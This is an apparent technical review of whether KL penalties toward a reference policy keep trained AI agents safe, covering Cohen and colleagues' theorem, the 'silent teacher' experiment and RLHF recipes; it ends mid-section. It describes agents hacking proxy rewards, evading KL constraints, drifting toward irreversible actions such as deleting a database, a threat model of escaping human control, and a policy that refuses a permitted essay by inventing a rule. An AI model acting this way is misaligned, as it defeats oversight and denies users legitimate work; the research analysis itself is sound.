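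The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. The theorem also uses the complexity of an event E, which is a set of possible histories. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that determines whether a given history is in the set. "The red light is on" is a simple event if the history records the light directly.

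### The proof of Theorem 1

In the setting of Theorem 1, trusted humans chose the first actions in the history, and the imitator has learned from them. An event E then occurs for the first time. The agent has a utility function U, such as the sum of its rewards, and V* is the highest expected utility it could obtain from this point on. The theorem states that for any target v below V*, there is a policy whose expected utility exceeds v and whose total divergence from the imitator is small.

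1. Write a program π* that searches through possible policies until it finds one with an expected utility above v, and then follows it.
2. Take any hypothesis ν about the demonstrator and build a variant, ν′, with the instruction "behave like ν until E has happened, then behave like π*".
3. Compare the lengths. The program for ν′ is that for ν plus some additional code of at most Δ bits. This code has to recognise E, compute U, and run the search. The prior weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
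4. Update on the past. E had never happened before, so ν and ν′ gave identical predictions for every recorded action. The data leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.
5. Add up the variants. The weights of all the hypotheses sum to one, so the weights of their variants sum to at least 2^(−Δ). Now that E has happened, every variant predicts the same behaviour, π*.

The imitator therefore gives any sequence of future actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it, so the total divergence KL(π*||π0) is at most Δ bits, or 0.69·Δ nats.

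The proof needs a variant of every hypothesis because a program that maximised reward from the start would have predicted the human data badly and lost almost all its weight. Each ν′ instead has the same predictive record as the hypothesis it copies. If the data have left 70% of the weight on one hypothesis and 30% on another, their variants hold at least 0.7·2^(−Δ) and 0.3·2^(−Δ). Data that change which hypotheses lead therefore do not reduce the variants' combined share.

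If Δ is 30 bits, the imitator gives π* a share of about one in a billion. An agent that follows π* for its whole future has a total divergence from the imitator of at most 21 nats. Over 1,000 actions, this averages about 0.02 nats per action, which a developer who watches only the average could easily overlook. Most of the divergence is likely to come at the start, when the agent's actions first distinguish it from the demonstrator.

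The 2024 preprint states the bound as Δ divided by log 2, but step 5 implies Δ multiplied by log 2. With natural logarithms and Δ = 30, the printed bound is 43 nats, while the bound from step 5 is 21. The printed bound is still true, but it is about twice as loose as the one the proof establishes.

Suppose the agent receives at most 1 unit of reward per action, imitation earns an average of 0.5, and 1,000 actions remain. Switching to π* gains up to 500 units and incurs a penalty of at most 21β. Pure imitation could score better only if the penalty weight β were above about 24. The penalty can be too weak even if the imitator is nearly certain of the next action, because it can give π* a share of one in a billion and still put almost all the probability on one sensible choice. Low entropy at each step therefore does not guarantee that a reference policy constrains long plans.

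### What goes into Δ

Cohen and colleagues write Δ as K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, and they describe it as small. K(U) is also small if the agent's utility is the sum of its rewards.

The number u is the target v multiplied by the probability that the Bayesian model assigned to the history so far. No program can compute the model's probabilities exactly, so the search in step 1 cannot directly check whether a policy's value exceeds v. But it can approximate the product of the policy's value and the history's probability from below, and stop once the estimate exceeds u.

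The authors say little about how large K(u) is, beyond noting that v can be adjusted to make u a simple number. We can estimate it roughly, because a very small number can be specified by its exponent and a few leading digits. For a history that takes n bits to encode, the exponent is about n. A standard code for whole numbers, used in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), takes about log₂ n + 2·log₂ log₂(n+1) bits, plus a constant. For a history of a trillion bits, this comes to about 51 bits. So Δ = 30 is probably too low for an agent with a long history, and 100 may be more realistic. The total would then be 69 nats, or 0.07 nats per action over 1,000 actions.

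### Simple new events keep occurring

The amount of training data does not appear directly in the theorem. It matters mainly because the more an imitator has seen, the more complicated a description must be to pick out something new. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in a person's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life.

This protection grows very slowly. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred, but eventually will, grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "the history has reached length T", which is about as complex as the number T. Most numbers near seven million need more than 20 bits to describe, but some far larger ones, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 100, need only a short program. There is always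 a later time with an unusually short description, and the agent can imitate the demonstrator without penalty until then.

The proposition does not limit how long the wait for the next very simple number can be, and that number may lie far beyond the end of the agent's task. But the agent doesn't have to wait for one, because every step is unprecedented in this sense. "Step 1,000,000" happens only once. The code for whole numbers describes that step in about 29 bits and step one trillion in about 51, so a millionfold increase in experience adds only about 22 bits, or 15 nats, to the penalty for switching at an arbitrary step.

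Under the theorem, familiar and unfamiliar states therefore differ only in degree. An imitator cannot rule out a change of behaviour even on an ordinary day, and a very new event only reduces the number of bits the change needs. Ebtekar and Cohen measure this difference by stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts at exactly the present moment. For the n-th occurrence of E, it is at most about K(E) + K(n). The thousandth occurrence of an event can therefore need up to 17 bits (11.5 nats) more than the first.

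More reassuringly, their paper also shows that if the program is a random string of bits, the probabilities that it halts at each successive moment of a history add up to less than one. Fewer than 1,000 moments can therefore have a probability of halting of one in 1,000 or more. Moments when a universal prior readily disregards the past are rare, but an agent that can wait may need only one.

Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They conclude that designers should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation in a reference policy, and instead propose the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which asks for help when it is unsure.

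### Why total variation distance does worse

Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, a common alternative, would protect less, even if the reference were the trusted policy itself. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes.

Suppose the reference policy never takes a catastrophic action, and the proxy reward rates this action highest. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets the agent take it 10% of the time. The limit would allow the same 10-point increase for an action the reference takes 5% of the time, because only the size of the change counts. Under a KL penalty, the agent would still never take the catastrophic action. If the reference took it once in a million times, raising it to 10% would produce a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats, compared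 with 0.4 nats if the reference took it once in a thousand.

Theorem 2 states that under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the agent's utility function. If a policy raised the probability of a suboptimal action, moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would increase expected utility without increasing the distance from the reference, so the policy could not have been the best. When the proxy reward is wrong, these optimal actions are the ones the designers most want to suppress. The problem in Theorem 1 therefore comes from using an imitator in place of the demonstrator, and replacing KL divergence with total variation would make it worse.

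### How tight would a budget have to be?

Designers can replace the penalty with a KL budget, a cap on the total divergence over an episode. If the budget is well below Δ bits, the agent cannot simply switch to π*. Cohen and colleagues say the limit needs to be fairly tight.

A limit on average divergence still allows the agent to follow π* with some probability q and otherwise imitate the reference. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence of this mixture is at most q times that of π*. The table shows the value of q that each divergence budget permits under this bound.

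| Total budget | Δ = 30 bits | Δ = 100 bits | Δ = 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1 nat | 5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 nats | 24% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 21 nats | 100% | 30% | 3% |

With Δ = 30, a budget of 1 nat for an entire lifetime permits a 5% chance of following π*, which is far too high if the outcome is catastrophic. Yet even that budget would leave the agent little room to improve on its demonstrators. The budget does limit the risk, but making the risk negligible may require one so small that the agent does little except imitate. If Δ were in the thousands, a budget large enough for a useful agent could be much safer.

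### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists. If π* fits within the budget, the best policy within the budget must achieve at least as much utility as π*, so the conclusion also holds for a perfect optimiser. It may not hold for a trained network, because the proof uses an exhaustive search that no real computer could finish for a complicated environment.

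Learning by trial and error may also miss the policy. An agent that starts as a copy of the reference might at first try it only once in a billion episodes. Training could still reach it gradually if partial versions earned some additional reward, because each success would make the next step more likely. An agent that plans ahead could find it without first trying it by chance. In their abstract, Cohen and colleagues describe present systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. However, they trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral, and it found a simple and undesirable way to earn reward within its budget.

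### The choice of programming language

Program length depends on the programming language or, formally, on the universal machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. If "maximise the reward" takes 30 bits on one machine and 3,000 on another, the bound rises from 21 to about 2,100 nats and is too loose to be useful in practice.

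Past data do not reduce the machine's influence on the relative weights of the hypotheses in Theorem 1. Each ν′ agrees with its ν on all the past data, so the ratio between their weights remains whatever the machine made it. The usual reply, that the machine matters less as data accumulate, therefore does not work for these hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that for a short sequence one can choose a machine that predicts any continuation, but argues that long sequences remove this freedom. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes the related observation that the error bounds of Solomonoff induction are finite but can be arbitrarily large on a particular sequence.

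The difficulty is worse for anything that could run on a real computer. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), computable approximations built on different machines are not guaranteed to converge, so predictions based on a natural machine and a contrived one may never agree. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward under a universal prior, misbehave drastically.

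This dependence weakens the theorem's numbers more than it weakens the mechanism. On any fixed machine, Δ does not grow in proportion to the length of the agent's future, so Δ per action becomes small when the future is long enough. A designer could in principle choose a machine on which switching to reward maximisation takes a very long program, but nobody chooses the implicit language of a neural network this way.

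### Do neural networks resemble the ideal imitator?

Cohen and colleagues call their use of Solomonoff induction the main limitation of their negative results. They defend it as a formalism for extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that a failure in this setting should make us wary of systems that become more careful and open-minded. Their argument is a reasonable warning about where progress might lead, but it is weaker as a prediction about current networks, because a method can fail for an ideal reasoner without failing in the same way for every system that approximates one.

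Some researchers argue that the resemblance is already close. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) interprets the training of language models as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior. It shows that the approximate prior never gives a sequence more probability than the true prior does. This is an upper bound, but Theorem 1 requires a lower bound on the share of probability that the network leaves on policies that switch after E. The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the opposing view.

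*Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that deep networks may prefer simple functions without sharing Solomonoff's preferences. Every actual predictor corresponds to some computable way of measuring description length, and so favours simplicity in some sense. For a reference policy, we would need to know whether "behave normally until something new happens, then do this" is simple by the network's measure of description length.

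The theorem clearly doesn't cover the robot policies whose variance collapsed, because far from the demonstrations they assigned almost no probability to any action except the one they predicted. It is more likely to cover a language model, which can represent many different speakers and courses of action and adjusts its predictions to the text so far, including text the agent has written. If the agent begins a pattern, the model may soon assign a high probability to the pattern continuing, as the imitator did after the first pull of the lever.

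### When is near-maximal reward harmful?

Theorem 1 shows that the agent can achieve nearly the highest possible utility. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that this would be bad. They have in mind a real-world agent that could permanently obtain maximal reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward. They consider it fairly plausible that only unsafe strategies of this kind come close to the maximum, and they assume that the agent is clever enough to recognise them. In support, they cite earlier work on power-seeking agents and on the damage from optimising only some of the things people value.

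The assumption is much less convincing for a narrow task. A chess program that can only make legal moves does no harm by winning every game and earning the maximal reward. If a reward correctly measures whether a treatment cures a disease, a constraint weak enough to permit new methods would even be an advantage. How worrying the theorem is depends on how much damage an optimiser could do by exploiting errors in its reward.

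The agent must also predict the results of its actions after E. The theorem's utility is an expectation under the agent's own Bayesian model of the environment, which is based on no more direct experience of the new situation than the imitator has. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the same kind of uncertainty can make an agent cautious. If the agent already expects rewards near the top of the range it considers possible, it has little to gain and much to lose from a new situation. An agent with poor rewards and a chance of far better ones has an incentive to take that risk.

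## Do trained language models exploit weak constraints from the reference?

In at least one experiment, a language model trained under a tight KL budget learned to evade the constraint from its reference policy while adding little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues rewarded a simulated teacher for making a student sound happy, and the teacher learned to say nothing. Experiments that vary β have also produced reward hacking, where a model earns a high proxy reward in a way its designers did not intend. However, some of those failures happened on ordinary prompts, so a weak penalty could explain them even if the reference was informative.

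### The silent teacher

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a teacher and a student hold a written conversation. The agent writes the teacher's lines. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model that only predicts text, writes the student's lines and also serves as the reference policy for the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier rates how positive it sounds from 0 to 1, and this rating is the agent's reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. Cheerful replies are plausible evidence of good teaching, but a school would not want to maximise them above all else.

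The first experiments used the usual per-token penalty with a fixed weight, but none of the weights tried worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning.

They then built a KL budget into the network. For each token, the network outputs a distribution p and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program mixes p with the reference, π = α·p + (1 − α)·π0, and searches for the α between 0 and 1 that gives the chosen divergence. After the agent picks a token, the program deducts log(π/π0) for that token from the budget. The agent can therefore use almost all of the budget at the start of a conversation or spread it out. The budget rose gradually from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

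The experiment included three agents trained with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. One of the 10-nat agents was excluded because it earned much less reward than the others. Excluding it is reasonable if the question is how a well-optimised agent behaves, but it leaves only three runs at each budget.

The 20-nat agents learned to leave the teacher's lines blank, and the student's replies became blank too. The classifier rates a blank reply as neutral, worth 0.5. A cheerful reply can earn more, but blank replies are shorter, so more of them fit into an episode. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a blank one takes 8. Then 240 tokens can fit six ordinary exchanges, worth at most 6 in total, or 30 blank ones, worth 15. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies.

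Most of the divergence came from the first few blank lines, where Mixtral gave a high probability to the teacher speaking. After several blanks, Mixtral predicted another, so the agent could continue with little further divergence. Similarly, in the power plant example, only the first pull of the lever added much divergence. The agents limited to 10 nats could not make the change in spacing or guarantee silence, but they used nearly all of that limit to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

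The set-up may have helped them, because the program sampled the student's lines with very little randomness. The student therefore probably kept to the silent pattern more reliably than a person would.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimised teacher. The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
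|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens without raising the total budget, so the same budget had to cover more tokens. Blank lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.04 nats per token, but the teacher was silent more often with the larger total. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence instead of the average per token.

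### How rare are silent teachers in real text?

Cohen and colleagues use a short calculation to argue against a less worrying explanation of the result, that real teachers often ignore their students and the agent is copying its demonstrators. If the agent always falls into a certain pattern of behaviour, and the reference falls into it with probability p, the agent's total divergence from the reference is at least log(1/p). If the total is at most 10 nats, p must be at least e^(−10), or about one in 22,000.

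The paper calls it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If this is right, the agent is within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data. Proposition 1 allows this kind of gap.

The calculation assumes that the agent falls silent in nearly every conversation, but the 10-nat agents only partly succeeded. An agent that falls silent half the time can stay within 10 nats even if the reference gives silence a probability of one in two billion. The 20-nat agents were silent more reliably, but their bound is e^(−20), about one in 485 million. Real text might well contain blank dialogue at that rate, since empty templates and badly extracted transcripts would count. The authors rely on their judgement of what is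 plausible and do not count such cases.

A better imitator would not remove the whole problem either. After ten blank lines in a row, an eleventh is a likely continuation, so even a perfect predictor of text would expect it, whereas a careful teacher who noticed the blank lines would start talking. Using a perfect predictor as the reference would only increase the penalty for the first few blank lines.

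As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not test the theory's link between simplicity and optimality. In Theorem 1, an imitator cannot rule out reward-maximising behaviour because a short program can describe it. In the experiment, silence is simple for a different reason and happens to earn a high reward. The experiment does show an agent steering a predictive model into a simple pattern that the model had not ruled out.

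The paper also does not measure how unfamiliar the states were. The conversation opens in an ordinary way, and the paper does not compare it with Mixtral's training data or repeat the training from a more unusual opening. The experiment therefore cannot show that unfamiliarity made the reference easier to exploit.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which an attacker alters very slightly to fool a classifier. In both cases, an optimiser finds a small permitted change with a large effect. The commenter suggested measuring divergence at several scales, for example on a summary of the conversation as well as on its tokens. "The teacher never answers" would be a strange summary even if each blank line looked normal in context. The commenter offered this as a guess that would need testing.

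### Raising the penalty weight

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already studied over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by training policies on a proxy reward while tracking a "gold" reward that stood in for what people want. According to Cohen and colleagues, the gold reward rose and then fell in a roughly quadratic curve as the policy was optimised further from its reference.

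Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with newer models. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored replies from 0 to 9. They trained a smaller judge, based on Qwen3-14B, to predict those scores, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B to earn high scores from that judge. They tried KL penalty weights (β) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking at each one. They describe this as consistent with the 2023 work, where a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward.

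The paper reports that policies reached high scores from the smaller judge at penalty weights above 0.01. A larger penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so "above" may be a mistake for "below".

These weights were probably too small to show whether a strong penalty would help. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several replies to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, σ. Maximising r/σ − β·KL is the same as maximising r − βσ·KL, so each nat of KL lowers the objective by roughly βσ points on the original reward scale.

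If σ is 1 point, a gain of 4 points at β = 0.1 offsets the penalty for 40 nats of divergence from the reference, twice the larger budget in the teacher experiment. At β = 0.001, the same gain offsets the penalty for 4,000 nats. As the sampled replies become more alike in score, σ shrinks, so a smaller gain is enough to offset the same divergence.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept the KL penalty weight on a smaller model, Pythia 1B, in a summarisation task. As expected, larger weights kept the policy closer to its reference but limited its exploration. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, reached the highest peak gold reward at a moderate divergence. The paper argues that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves, while SignCert-PO controls the direction by suppressing updates where the reward model is unreliable.

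The contrast is slightly overstated, because a KL penalty favours actions that are likely under the reference. But the penalty does not depend on where the proxy reward is wrong.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also tries to steer training toward regions where the reward is accurate. The method penalises large gradients, which favours "flat" solutions, where small changes to the network's weights make little difference. The paper reports that reward models were more accurate in these flat regions. The method beat a KL penalty in several experiments and prevented policies from gaming a language-model judge on mathematics problems.

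They also found that reference resets, which replace the reference with a more recent version of the policy during training, led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the view that staying close to the original reference is what keeps the proxy reward reliable.

A very large β would stop reward hacking that the reference does not already engage in, but only by making the agent imitate the reference. Online commenters on Cohen and colleagues' paper disagreed about how limiting that is. One argued that where we can extrapolate rewards, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards generalise further, since people can sensibly reward curing malaria even if they would not have taken the same steps themselves. The sweeps of β do not show which of them is right.

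### When a strong penalty preserves mistakes

A strong penalty can do harm if the reference makes mistakes that the reward doesn't penalise. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) demonstrates this with a model small enough that every probability can be computed exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to the right answer and, by mistake, to one particular wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time. On an average problem, the rewarded wrong answer had about 13% of the model's total probability on the two rewarded answers.

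The right answer and the accepted wrong answer earn the same reward, so the optimal regularised policy keeps the reference's ratio between them. When the checker accepted each wrong string on only one problem, training without a penalty reached an accuracy of 0.978, higher than that ratio would give. All the problems share one network, so training on the 63 problems where the checker rejected a string helped to lower that string's probability on the one problem where the checker accepted it.

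Raising β to 0.3 restored the reference's mix of right and wrong answers and cut accuracy to 0.821. With that mix, a policy that gave only accepted answers could reach at most about 0.87. The rest of the loss comes from rejected answers, which the policy also kept giving because of the penalty.

The initial training implies that the harm is greatest where the reference is least informed. For each problem, 3% of the training data demonstrated the accepted wrong answer. The rest gave the right answer with a set probability between 0 and 0.9, and otherwise a random string. Where that probability was 0.9, the reference gives the right answer about 87% of the time and the accepted wrong one about 3% of the time. When the optimal regularised policy gives an accepted answer to such a problem, it is wrong about 3% of the time.

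On a problem at the 0 end, the reference is almost uniform. It assigns the right answer a probability of only 0.01, the same as most other strings, and the accepted wrong answer about 0.04. This slight bias toward one wrong string would make about 80% of the same policy's accepted answers wrong.

A penalty would also help in another setting, where the checker accepted the same wrong string on every problem. Training without a penalty at a higher learning rate increased that string's share of accepted answers by 60 percentage points. A strong penalty would have kept the share at its original level, according to the closed form. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. They planted the errors in a tiny network, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models.

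*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) identifies a related drawback. If the reference sometimes gives bad outputs, a policy trained close to the optimum can only make them rarer by giving up some of its return, penalty included. The penalty discourages this improvement as well as reward hacking.

### Uninformative reference or weak penalty?

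A weak penalty alone is enough to allow reward hacking. The main runs by Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty. In one set of runs, the judge that supplied the reward reasoned step by step before scoring. When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, one policy trained this way refused, invented a rule that forbade such essays, and praised its own refusal. The gold-standard judge gave this response a high score, and the policy used the same strategy consistently across the 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected.

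The original Llama model would almost certainly have written the essay, so a strong penalty for departing from it would have discouraged the refusal. The failure does not depend on any gap in the reference's knowledge. In the multiplication experiment, by contrast, a strong penalty did harm, and according to the calculation above, most of that harm was on problems where the reference was close to random.

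The silent teacher fits neither description well. The penalty was high on the first blank lines because Mixtral gave them low probability, and low on later ones because Mixtral by then gave them high probability. The agent needed only enough budget at the start to reach a point in the conversation where blank lines were likely under the reference, so the reference did not have to be diffuse at every step.

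The forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* similarly, though informally, suggests that the penalty mostly acts on sentences and prevents gibberish, but does little to constrain long-term plans. A model could then write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking.

An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to vary prompt familiarity and the KL budget independently and keep the proxy reward fixed. If agents with equal total divergence hacked the reward more on unfamiliar prompts, the reference's lack of evidence would itself be contributing to the hacking. If hacking depended only on total divergence, a tighter budget would be the obvious remedy. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

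### Which training recipes still use the penalty?

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, and again in the 2025 conference version of their paper, that developers regularise all current cutting-edge language models toward a purely predictive base policy. This no longer holds for published recipes. There are exceptions such as GLM-5, and the reference is usually an instruction-tuned model rather than a pure predictor of text.

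Developers still use the penalty in most RLHF, and Lambert notes that they also use it to train reasoning models on answers that a program can check. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, penalised divergence from a reference but added the penalty directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has since varied the penalty's strength by domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics.

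DeepSeek also changed how it estimates the divergence, because the estimate could destabilise training even with a sensible reference. The standard estimate compares the two policies on sampled tokens, and its gradient can become extremely large and noisy when the current policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. DeepSeek corrects for this by multiplying the estimate by the ratio between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the text.

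Research recipes also vary in their use of the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with software tools, sets β to zero. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it did not improve performance. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for work on catalysts, keeps a penalty to protect the model's language and formatting and to prevent "exploitative outputs". *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a weight of only 0.001 on a set of school mathematics problems. None of these papers shows what the developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude do.

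Recipes without a penalty often still use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value under the policy that generated the data. Clipping restrains each update, but many small updates can add up to a large departure from the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that without the penalty (β = 0), the objective does not depend on the base model. Nothing in the objective therefore counteracts the accumulated drift.

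Some similar-looking penalties have a different purpose. In another experiment, *Target Policy Optimization* penalised divergence from the policy that had just generated the training data. Without that penalty, GRPO's error increased over training when rewards were sparse. This is evidence that a penalty can stabilise training, but the reference was a recent snapshot of the agent, so the experiment did not test whether staying close to a trusted demonstrator helps.

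KL divergence has also become a training objective. In on-policy distillation, a student model π generates text and is trained to minimise KL(π||π_t), its divergence from a teacher model π_t. *GVPO++* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to KL-regularised reinforcement learning with β = 1 and a reward of log(π_t/π′), where π′ is any reference policy. The closed-form optimal policy multiplies π′ by exp(log(π_t/π′)), which gives π_t for any choice of π′.

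According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses this method and computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary. A student trained only this way has no separate proxy reward to exploit. It learns to match its teacher's outputs in the states that training reaches, including those where the teacher has no evidence.

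## How does a policy that stays close to the reference reach unfamiliar states?

An agent can stay close to its reference policy at every step and still reach states that the reference rarely or never visits. Small changes in its actions can add up over an episode until an unlikely outcome becomes almost certain. An agent that plans ahead may also seek out states where the reference spreads its probability over many actions, because it can get high rewards there with a smaller penalty. Some researchers therefore penalise the agent based on the states it visits instead of the actions it takes. This worked better in several simulations, but it relies on an estimate that is hardest to make in unfamiliar states.

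### Small deviations add up

Suppose a reference policy takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent takes it with probability 0.01. The KL divergence at each step is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats.

Suppose that at each step the reference has a 0.1% chance of deleting a database and the agent has a 1% chance. Over 300 steps, the reference has a 26% chance of deleting it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), and the agent has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The agent's KL divergence from the reference is about 0.014 nats each time it makes this choice. If the choice ends once the database is gone, the agent makes it about 95 times on average, so the expected total divergence is only about 1.3 nats.

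The total is low because the agent can wait to delete the database. Deleting it at the first step would give a total of log(1000), or 6.9 nats. If the agent instead behaves as the reference does in the 26% of episodes where the reference deletes the database, it is certain to delete it at some point, and the total is log(1/0.26), or about 1.35 nats. Over 3,000 steps, the reference would delete the database in 95% of episodes, so making deletion certain in the same way would give a total of only 0.05 nats.

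If trusted humans would never delete the database, the 0.001 is an error by the imitator. Over 300 steps, that error makes the imitator's behaviour depart badly from theirs, even before any reward is involved.

*TeamTR* (2026), which trains teams of language models, uses the chain rule behind these totals, by which the divergence of a whole message is the expected sum of the divergences of its tokens. It also uses Pinsker's inequality, by which a divergence of D nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(D/2). That limit is about 8 percentage points for a single step at 0.014 nats and about 82 points for the episode at 1.3 nats, which is enough to allow the rise from 26% to 95%. A KL budget for the whole episode would limit the rise, but it would have to be tight, because even 0.1 nats would let the agent raise the chance from 26% to about 47%.

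An agent can also depart from the reference at only a few decisive steps. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies language models that earn a reward when their answer matches the majority of their own sampled answers. It argues that a per-token penalty encourages such a model to change only the tokens of the final answer, because changing the reasoning too would be penalised at many more tokens.

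This argument is based only on the number of positions, not on the size of the penalty at each one. If the reasoning has nearly determined the answer, the reference gives any other answer a tiny probability, and switching at the end can incur a larger penalty than changing the reasoning slightly early on. Deviating incurs the smallest penalty where the reference still gives more than one answer a substantial probability.

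### The value of a diffuse reference

To choose between states, an agent that plans ahead needs to know what each state is worth after penalties. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses the soft value, which in the notation here is

V(s) = β · log Σ π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β).

V(s) is the highest value of E[Q(s,a)] − β · KL(π||π0) that any policy can achieve in s. Under the optimal policy, log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)] equals [Q(s,a) − V(s)]/β for every action. Substituting this into the KL term cancels Q and leaves V(s).

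The soft value of the next state, s′, then enters the value of the current action. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) gives the relation, which in this notation is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action can therefore be attractive only because it leads to a state where the reference is less restrictive.

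In the earlier four-action example, where only D earns a reward (of 3) and β = 1, the state with a uniform reference has a value of log(0.75 + 0.25·e³), or about 1.75. The state where the reference puts 0.997 on A and 0.001 on D has a value of log(0.999 + 0.001·e³), or about 0.02. The rewards are the same in both states, so the difference of 1.73 comes entirely from the reference.

Suppose a corridor leads to a familiar room, where the reference favours action A, and an unfamiliar one, where it is uniform. The reference enters the unfamiliar room 1% of the time. If the agent makes one decision in whichever room it enters, the optimal agent enters the unfamiliar room about 5% of the time. With three decisions and no discounting, this rises to 65%, and with five it rises to 98%. Entering for certain incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats, but the agent recovers this over its later decisions.

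A larger penalty weight can increase the difference in value between the two rooms.

| β | Value with uniform reference | Value with 0.997 on A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 2.31 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 0.17 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.02 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

When β is very small, the agent can choose D in either state with little penalty, so it has little reason to prefer one state to the other. When β is very large, the agent mostly imitates the reference, and the value of each state is roughly the average reward the reference earns there. The difference in value between the states is greatest at intermediate β. A developer who raised β from 0.1 to 0.5 to keep the agent in the familiar room would make the unfamiliar room more valuable relative to the familiar one. The agent would still enter the unfamiliar room less often than at β = 0.1, however many decisions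 each room offered, because the penalty per nat at the door would rise fivefold and the difference in value only about fourfold.

### When the attraction fails or reverses

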